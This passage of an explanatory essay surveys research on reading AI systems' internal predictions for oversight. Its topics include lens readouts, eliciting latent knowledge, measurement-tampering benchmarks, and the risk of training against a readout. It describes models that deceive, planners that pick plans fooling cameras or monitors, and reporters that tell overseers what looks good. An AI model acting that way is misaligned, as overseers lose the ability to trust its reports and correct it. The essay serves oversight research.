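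To check whether the word directions were special, the researchers also built probes for the unspoken concepts without the lens. They split each probe into a part made of up to 25 word directions and a remainder. The table shows how often the model's top answer followed the swap in Sonnet 4.5:

| What the researchers swapped | Prompts or trials | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Unspoken concept, using word directions | 50 | 70% |
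| Unspoken concept, word part of the probe | 90 | 61% |
| Unspoken concept, remainder of the probe | 90 | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word part held at its original value | 90 | 6% |
| One concept across different questions, such as France for China | 192 | 40% |
| The same swap at double strength | 192 | 53% |

The word part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance but most of its effect on the answer. The last two rows test whether a single swap changes the capital, the language and the continent together. Swapping worked best for countries and badly for small numbers, whose token directions were only weakly active to begin with.

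The lens can also reveal a word the model is preparing to write. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the readout at the start of the next line contained "fight", the rhyme the model went on to use. Swapping it for "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme had influenced the wording that led up to it. Like the planned moves in the Sokoban agent, this is a forecast of the model's own output, not of how its surroundings would respond.

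Comparing a base model with its further-trained version suggests what the later training changes. In one prompt, a user reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and feeling no more pain. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels", while the further-trained model's contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The further-trained model had begun to assess the situation before the user asked anything. Because the later training included more than reinforcement learning, the comparison can't show how much of the change came from reward.

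### Are text-trained models easier to audit?

Text-trained models have one strong advantage for an overseer, because a lens readout, unlike a probe's output, could contain "lamp" without anyone having thought to look for lamps. The readout also passes through the model's own output step, so it doesn't depend on a second language model that might invent details. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes Nanda's replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

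One objection is that much of what a model does may not depend on these concepts. The word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. This is weak evidence, since a small part of the activity can control a great deal, but experiments on particular tasks support the objection. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction in its activity with the "French" one. The model then answered as if the passage were in French when asked to name its language or a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

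In another test, the model continued text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared in the readout, and the same swap changed the answer. When asked, the model put the information into a readable form, but it did not rely on that form to break lines.

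An agent that has moved thousands of blocks past thousands of cups might handle cups in the same automatic way. Its readout could then omit a cup that affects every push. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour could also become automatic with enough practice, and they don't claim that monitoring the lens is sufficient.

A word can also appear in the readout without being a forecast. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already contained "whale" and "submarine". Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more likely to appear than not mentioning it. The lens returns a list of tokens without the grammar that connects them, so "cup", "block" and "fall" could mean that the cup will fall, that the block will, or that the agent should prevent both. Many concepts also have no single token, and some readouts made no sense to the researchers.

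A training experiment suggests how much the readable part can matter. Researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit to fabricating a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the model's internal directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, which instructed the model to deceive users, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for such words raised it to 0.23. The removal therefore reversed most of the improvement on the first test and about half on the second. An auditor can use the lens to find concerns worth investigating, but the absence of a word is weak evidence that the model doesn't anticipate something.

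### Training an agent to predict what its actions will do

Pretraining rarely shows a model what follows its own actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RWML, a method that trains a model to predict these consequences. The agent first collects its own experience. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an action might be "go to sidetable 1", and the next observation lists what is on the table. The model receives the history and the action, writes out some reasoning and predicts the next observation.

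An embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, compares the prediction with the real observation. The reward is 1 if they are close enough and 0 otherwise. Although this is reinforcement learning, the reward contains nothing about success in the household task. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several predictions for the same situation and gives each one the advantage

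$$A = \frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group. Predictions with a positive advantage become more likely.

The researchers then tested the same model as an agent. Its success rate on ALFWorld had risen from 13.0% to 32.6%. A different model's rate on $\tau^2$-Bench, a customer-service test with tools, had risen from 31.9% to 38.8%. After further training on task success, the agents reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on $\tau^2$-Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for training on task success alone. Training the ALFWorld model to reproduce the next observation word for word instead lowered its success rate to 2.8%.

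Yu and colleagues also trained a control rewarded only for using the right format. It reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, and they conclude that the gains came from learning a world model. But this control may have learned very little of anything, because once every response in a group has the right format, all the rewards are equal, no response has an advantage, and the reward stops changing the model.

### The audit with wrong observations and coin flips

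Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same explanation with stricter controls in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the model that RWML had used on ALFWorld. The first was rewarded for predicting the true next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different moment, so its targets looked normal but were wrong. The third had its reward decided by a coin flip. All other training conditions were the same.

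The researchers used another language model to judge prediction accuracy, then had each agent attempt every ALFWorld task 64 times. In one setting the prompt listed the available actions, and in the other the agent had to write valid actions itself.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | One attempt, with list | Solved within 64, with list | One attempt, no list | Solved within 64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
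| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin-flip reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

When the agent was given a list of actions, training on true observations raised single-attempt success by 25.8 percentage points over no training, but only 2.7 points of that gain depended on using the right observations. Without a list, the agent trained on true observations did worst of the three trained versions. A second training method, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the next observation, gave a similar result, with 29.3% success for true observations and 26.7% for mismatched ones. Results from ScienceWorld, another text game, are less informative because single-attempt success stayed below 2% under all training conditions.

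All the trained agents repeated themselves less than the untrained one and more often considered several actions before choosing. The number of tasks solved rose along with this broader search, but the study doesn't establish that the search caused the rise. On VisualWebArena, where agents use websites through screenshots, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8% with coin-flip training (from 70 to 80 of 201 tasks). The 95% interval for the gain was 1 to 19 tasks.

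It is unclear why a coin-flip reward would help. The coin is independent of the text it scores, so on average its rewards don't favour any response. Every version of the GRPO training also included a small bonus for varied output, which could broaden the search. Chance may also play a part. In a further test, the researchers shuffled the true-observation rewards within each group, so that they no longer indicated which prediction was right. With this nearly uninformative reward, the model solved 71.5% of tasks within 64 attempts, 16 points below the coin flip. The study reports no repeated training runs that would show how much of such a gap is luck.

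The audit therefore weakens the claim that better prediction explains RWML's gains, but it doesn't show that accurate prediction is useless. During the household tasks, the agents are prompted to reason about their current situation and choose an action, but not to predict the result. Unlike a planner that ranks actions by their predicted results, these agents can get better at prediction and still act without predicting anything.

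### Stated, internal and decisive predictions

Such an agent's "prediction" can mean three things to an overseer. The *stated* prediction is the one the agent writes. The *internal* prediction is the one represented in its activations, which a probe or lens might recover. The *decisive* prediction is the one its action depended on, so a different prediction would have led to a different action.

In one of Che and colleagues' examples, an agent's stated prediction did not determine what it did. The agent, which had been trained on mismatched observations, was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It wrote that heating the apple there wouldn't work, considered the stove, and then used the microwave anyway. This worked, and the agent completed the task. An overseer relying on the written prediction would have expected the action to fail and could not have explained why the agent chose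 it.

Agents that act alike can also make very different predictions. The researchers compared a model trained on true observations with one trained on mismatched observations. At 710 decision points, they measured the odds each model gave to the true next observation over a wrong one. The natural logarithms of these odds differed between the models by 9.19 on average, a factor of nearly 10,000 in the odds, yet the two models chose similar actions after reasoning. The researchers got these probabilities by asking each model for a prediction, which doesn't establish that the model made a prediction while choosing an action.

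An agent's later explanation has the same weakness. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so. But written reasoning sometimes contributes to the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active word directions, the model's performance on school mathematics fell much less if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. The written steps apparently did work that the model would otherwise have had to do internally.

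An auditor can test whether a stated prediction determines an agent's action by changing "the cup will stay upright" to "the cup will fall", leaving the rest of the context alone, and seeing whether the agent still pushes. To test an internal prediction, the auditor can make the equivalent swap in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that chose between A and B after being told that its last choice had made it happy or sad. The readout contained words for repeating or switching, and swapping them reversed the choice. But the swap changed the model's strategy rather than its expectation of what A or B would bring.

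If replacing "upright" with "fall" stops the push, the agent's choice depended on something the edit changed. The auditor should check that the edit didn't also alter the goal. If the agent pushes anyway, it may not care about the cup, or it may get the forecast from activity that editing the word directions doesn't change.

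## Expected, intended and undetected outcomes

An agent may push a cup, predicting that it will topple. The fall could be the purpose of the push, a step towards something else, or a side effect that made no difference to the choice. An overseer would respond differently in each case, but the predicted future can look the same in all three.

### When an outcome counts as intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that separates these cases. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still want the fire if the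 car were certain to burn anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

Another of their examples is a robotic surgeon whose patient is certain to die without an operation and will probably die with one. If the chance of survival with surgery is 10%, and the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0, then operating has an expected value of 0.1 and withholding surgery has an expected value of 0. The robot therefore operates, and the patient dies.

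The robot intended the death if it would no longer prefer to operate once withholding surgery also guaranteed death. Withholding surgery already guarantees death, so its value stays at 0 and operating is still better. The robot therefore did not intend the death. If the patient would also survive without surgery in the 10% of cases where surgery would save them, withholding it would be worth 0.1, as much as operating, so survival was the reason for the operation. But a model that predicted only the most likely future would have shown a dead patient and missed this intended outcome.

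Formally, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. The agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

where $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility when $Y$ takes the values it would have had under $\pi$. The definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would be enough. Otherwise an auditor could add the destruction of Alice's car to the insurance money and count both as intended.

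### What the planner's scores add

Suppose a planner compares two pushes. A hard push puts the block on its outline and topples the cup. A gentle push leaves the block 4 centimetres short and the cup standing. Three robots share one world model, so they predict the same two futures, but they have different costs. All three choose the hard push, which costs each of them 0. The table shows what the gentle push would cost:

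| What the cost measures | As predicted | If the cup fell anyway | If the block arrived anyway | If both happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's distance in centimetres | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 points for an upright cup | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The sum of both | 14 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

The robot whose cost measures only distance intended to move the block, and the fall was a side effect. The robot penalized for an upright cup intended the fall. The robot with the combined cost intended both, but neither outcome alone makes the gentle push as good as the hard one, so an auditor who tested one outcome at a time would wrongly conclude that it intended neither.

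The auditor can't distinguish the three robots using the rollouts alone. The auditor also needs the planner's scores and a rejected alternative, and must be able to score an altered future, because a logged score of 14 doesn't show how much the cup contributed. If the planner scores futures by comparing whole latent states with a goal image, the auditor has to change the cup's representation without changing anything else, which requires a reliable direction in latent space for the edit.

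An outcome can also matter as a means to another outcome. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and intends to acquire the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were already there. Similarly, if the cup stands in the block's way, toppling it could be a means even for a robot whose cost function measures only the block's distance from its outline. Changing the cup in the last predicted state would not reveal this, because the block would still be 4 centimetres short of the outline. The auditor has to remove the cup from the block's path early in the gentle push's rollout and let the model predict the rest. If the block now reaches its outline, the robot toppled the cup to clear the way.

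Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its utility. If a cup influences neither the cost nor the block, its fall can therefore only be a side effect. That doesn't make the fall acceptable, and some legal definitions of intent also include side effects that the person was almost certain would happen.

For agents without a planner, the researchers propose a behavioural test in which the auditor guarantees the outcome whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its route. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour.

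The behavioural test matches the utility-based definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and departs from its default only when doing so strictly increases its utility. Real systems may respond for other reasons. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were, or shifted its balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

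### A forecast that looks safe on camera

Asking whether an agent intended an outcome assumes that the auditor knows the model predicted it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describe how an auditor could miss an outcome even when the model's visible forecast is accurate. An AI system protects a diamond in a vault as follows:

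1. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show.
2. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

Some sequences of actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and people approve the sequence. To do so, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a truthful report of such facts *eliciting latent knowledge*.

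The same thing could happen to a robot that plans towards a goal image. If the arm held a photograph of the finished table in front of the camera, the predicted encoding would be very close to the goal's encoding. Even a perfect decoder would show a tidy table with the cup upright. Extra cameras would make this harder, but the search would then favor plans that fooled all of them.

The obvious remedy is a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on simple situations where they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training:

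- A *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

The translator and the simulator both give the right answers as long as people can tell what happened, so training on those situations doesn't favour the translator. Mistaken labels favour the simulator, because if people mislabel 20 of 1,000 videos, a perfect translator's answers differ from 20 of the labels while a perfect simulator's match them all. When the camera later shows a false picture, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

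A probe for the cup has the same weakness if its labels come from people watching the video. Labels from the simulator's true state are better, but only if the training examples include scenes where the camera view is misleading.

### Better labels, and why they may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues examined three ways to get labels that would separate the two reporters. In the first, one person operates the vault and tries to fool another, and the operator, who knows what happened, supplies the answers. But a reporter could learn to search through every trick a human might think of and still miss one that relied on physics no human understands.

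In the second, AI assistants help people learn more about the world so that they can label harder cases. Even if the assistants are honest, explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training it did. Its overseers would then still be unaware of some of what it had learned.

In the third, people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might not include familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case the people using it could no longer answer the question. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

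The report also considers ways of penalising the wrong kind of reporter during training and finds them insufficient, but it rejects any strategy that fails in even one plausible case. This standard suits its aim of finding a strategy that still works for systems far more capable than people. It doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Experiments with known answers

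To measure progress, researchers need cases where they know the truth but the readout's training labels don't reveal it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) represents the vault as short Python programs. A list initially contains a "Diamond" object, which later lines may remove. Three measurements check for a diamond's shine, hardness and name. Some programs remove the diamond but add a hard rock and overwrite the other two checks, so all three measurements are still positive.

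The researchers had 5,000 simple programs whose measurements they could trust and 20,000 others, of which 10% had positive measurements but no diamond. In one method, they trained a probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagreed, a sign of possible tampering, and then applied it to programs whose measurements were all positive. This method and three others beat the simple baselines on this dataset. The paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a detector trained on the true answers. On a more realistic dataset, where functions could pass their tests and still be wrong, none of the methods was much better than the baselines.

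In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, a sum counts as correct for Bob only if its first digit is one too high. They trained linear probes on the models' activity on Alice prompts and tested the probes on Bob prompts.

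The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy between truthful and untruthful contexts. When the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75%. The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers they sometimes matched the model's false output, so an auditor who probed those layers could have mistaken that output for what the model knew.

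Contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. In the harder test, it recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data. An anomaly detector, which flagged activity unlike that on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

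These are good results for cases in which the truth is an ordinary human concept and the errors follow a simple rule, but they don't test the case that worried ARC most, in which the model's concepts differ from ours. The same applies to *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), in which Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They could recover the word either by reading the model's internal activity or just by questioning it.

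Two proposals try to get the report from the model itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona inside the model that can draw on the model's internal states, instead of training a separate decoder to interpret them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains the model with evaluators of varying quality, tells it how good each one is, and then asks for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will extrapolate to an evaluator better than any it met in training, but this evaluator might still make the same kinds of mistakes, only less often.

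### What perfect feedback cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the world and *honest* if it is the value the agent considers most probable given what it observes. The two coincide for a capable agent with enough information, so rewarding true answers might seem to train honesty.

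Two theorems limit this approach. If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally learns to reproduce the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The second theorem applies to any training method that selects agents only by their performance and treats equally capable ones alike.

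The word "may" matters because the theorem rules out certainty but doesn't give the probability of a bad result. It also does not rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal activity or favour one kind of solution over another, though Friedl and colleagues don't offer one. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so even their definition of honesty does not address mismatched concepts.

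Under this definition, an honest answer can leave out a risk. If the agent puts the chance of a fall at 40%, its honest answer to "Will the cup fall?" is no, so an overseer should ask for the probability instead.

### LeCun's fixed costs

LeCun's 2022 JEPA proposal also includes a way to control what an agent pursues. A cost module scores every state $s$ that the world model predicts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

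Designers build in the intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$, which act like pain or hunger and are not changed by training. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ form a critic that learns to predict future intrinsic costs, and another module adjusts the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted total cost. LeCun has since called fixed terms that rule out harmful outcomes *guardrails*.

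A world model trained without reward adds no preferences to the planner, so designers can put the preferences in one place, as explicit costs, and inspect them. A cost term for hitting people applies before the robot moves, even to plans that nobody foresaw, and rewording an instruction doesn't remove it. Because the costs are explicit, an auditor can also alter the predicted futures and rescore them to find out which outcomes a plan was chosen to achieve.

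The cost function can penalise only what the latent state encodes. If the latent state omits the cup, the cost function cannot penalise the cup's fall. Even when the cup is encoded, someone has to specify which latent states represent a fall, usually by training a classifier. Any errors in that classifier remain in the cost function, even if later training does not change it.

Retraining the encoder can also change what a fixed cost formula penalises. Suppose the first latent number holds the cup's tilt, the second holds the block's position, and the cost is ten times the first number. Developers then retrain the encoder, and the new encoding predicts just as well but swaps the two numbers. The same formula now penalises the block's position and ignores the cup's tilt.

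Designers could freeze the encoder together with the cost, but the encoder would then stop learning. They could also tie costs to physical sensors, such as a force gauge on the arm, and train the world model to predict the readings. But a force gauge doesn't register a cup that the block knocks over, and a plan can lead to misleading readings from a sensor, just as it can from a camera. LeCun replies more broadly that engineers will improve guardrails step by step, as they made jet engines reliable. That works best for failures that are visible and survivable, and a plan that makes the predicted cost look low through misleading sensor readings may not be visible.

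### Could reading the world model be enough?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay on an AI safety forum, argues that being able to read and edit everything in an advanced AI's world model would be enough to align the AI, even if its plans and values remained opaque. Aligning it means making it reliably pursue what people want. With that access, developers could define the AI's goal using a concept in the world model, such as the diamond itself instead of the camera's picture of it. They could also discard everything except the world model, then train a new policy on it or write a search procedure by hand.

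The case for feasibility rests on two ideas. The first, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that useful high-level concepts are features of the world rather than the observer, so different learners should arrive at similar ones. The second is that a planner and many other parts of the AI must all use the same world model, which should push it towards a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could then read the whole model at once, instead of one concept at a time.

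The essay itself cites evidence against a single, consistent store of facts. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it wrote about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. The essay's author suspects that current systems aren't capable enough to need a unified model, or that they have one researchers haven't found. In V-JEPA 2, even a ball's direction of motion takes up dozens of dimensions, which is another reason for caution.

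One commenter objected that a model could contain several concepts that each roughly match a human one, and that training determines which concepts it lacks. If so, interpreting an arbitrary finished model would not be enough. The author agreed that an AI learns only the levels of abstraction it has a use for, but expected some targets, such as following the intent behind an instruction, to be better defined than "human values". Another commenter found the argument plausible for trees and dogs. For any concept, the AI has to devote enough capacity to learning it, and people have to be able to understand the result. Much of this disagreement depends on whether a capable model's concepts will correspond to ours, which ARC left open.

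A more basic objection is that knowing what a system believes doesn't show what it wants. Sobal and colleagues used the same world model for both approaching and fleeing by changing the sign of the cost. The essay answers that developers who discard the old policy don't need to know what it wanted. The same is already true of reward-free systems with a separate planner. The difficulty is then in choosing the new goal, where the objections to LeCun's costs apply again.

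It also assumes the world model has no goals of its own. The author concedes that this assumption may fail for very capable predictors. Such a system has to find the relevant part of its simulated world and translate it for people, which may require a general ability to plan. Training might then produce a system that aims to convince its readers rather than inform them.

### Training and searching against a readout

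Once a readout works, developers will be tempted to use it to improve behaviour, for instance by penalising the agent whenever the readout predicts a fallen cup. Suppose the latent state stores the chance of a fall twice, as (0.8, 0.8), and the readout uses only the first number. Training can lower the penalty by making the agent more careful, but it can also do so by changing the state to (0, 0.8) and making the transition model rely on the second number. The readout then predicts no fall, although the model's forecast and the agent's behaviour are unchanged.

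This can happen even if no part of the system aims to deceive. The optimiser makes whichever changes lower the loss, and making a fact undetectable to a simple readout may be easier than learning a safer way to push. Penalising a human simulator's reports has a similar effect, because it rewards futures that look good to people.

Freezing the world model prevents this, but a planner that filters its plans with the readout can still favor plans that the readout wrongly accepts. Suppose 500 of 1,000 candidate plans topple the cup, and the readout detects 98% of those falls and rejects no other plans. Of the 510 plans that remain, 10 topple the cup, so a plan picked at random would topple it about 2% of the time. But if toppling the cup always gets the block closer to its outline, the best-scoring plan will always be one of those 10. Measuring the readout's accuracy on ordinary plans would not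 reveal this problem.

An auditor can keep a second readout that neither training nor planning uses, and check whether it increasingly disagrees with the first. The second readout helps only if its errors differ from the first's, so it should use different layers, labels or methods. Comparing reported falls with real ones is a stronger check, if the people who record the real falls don't depend on the same camera.
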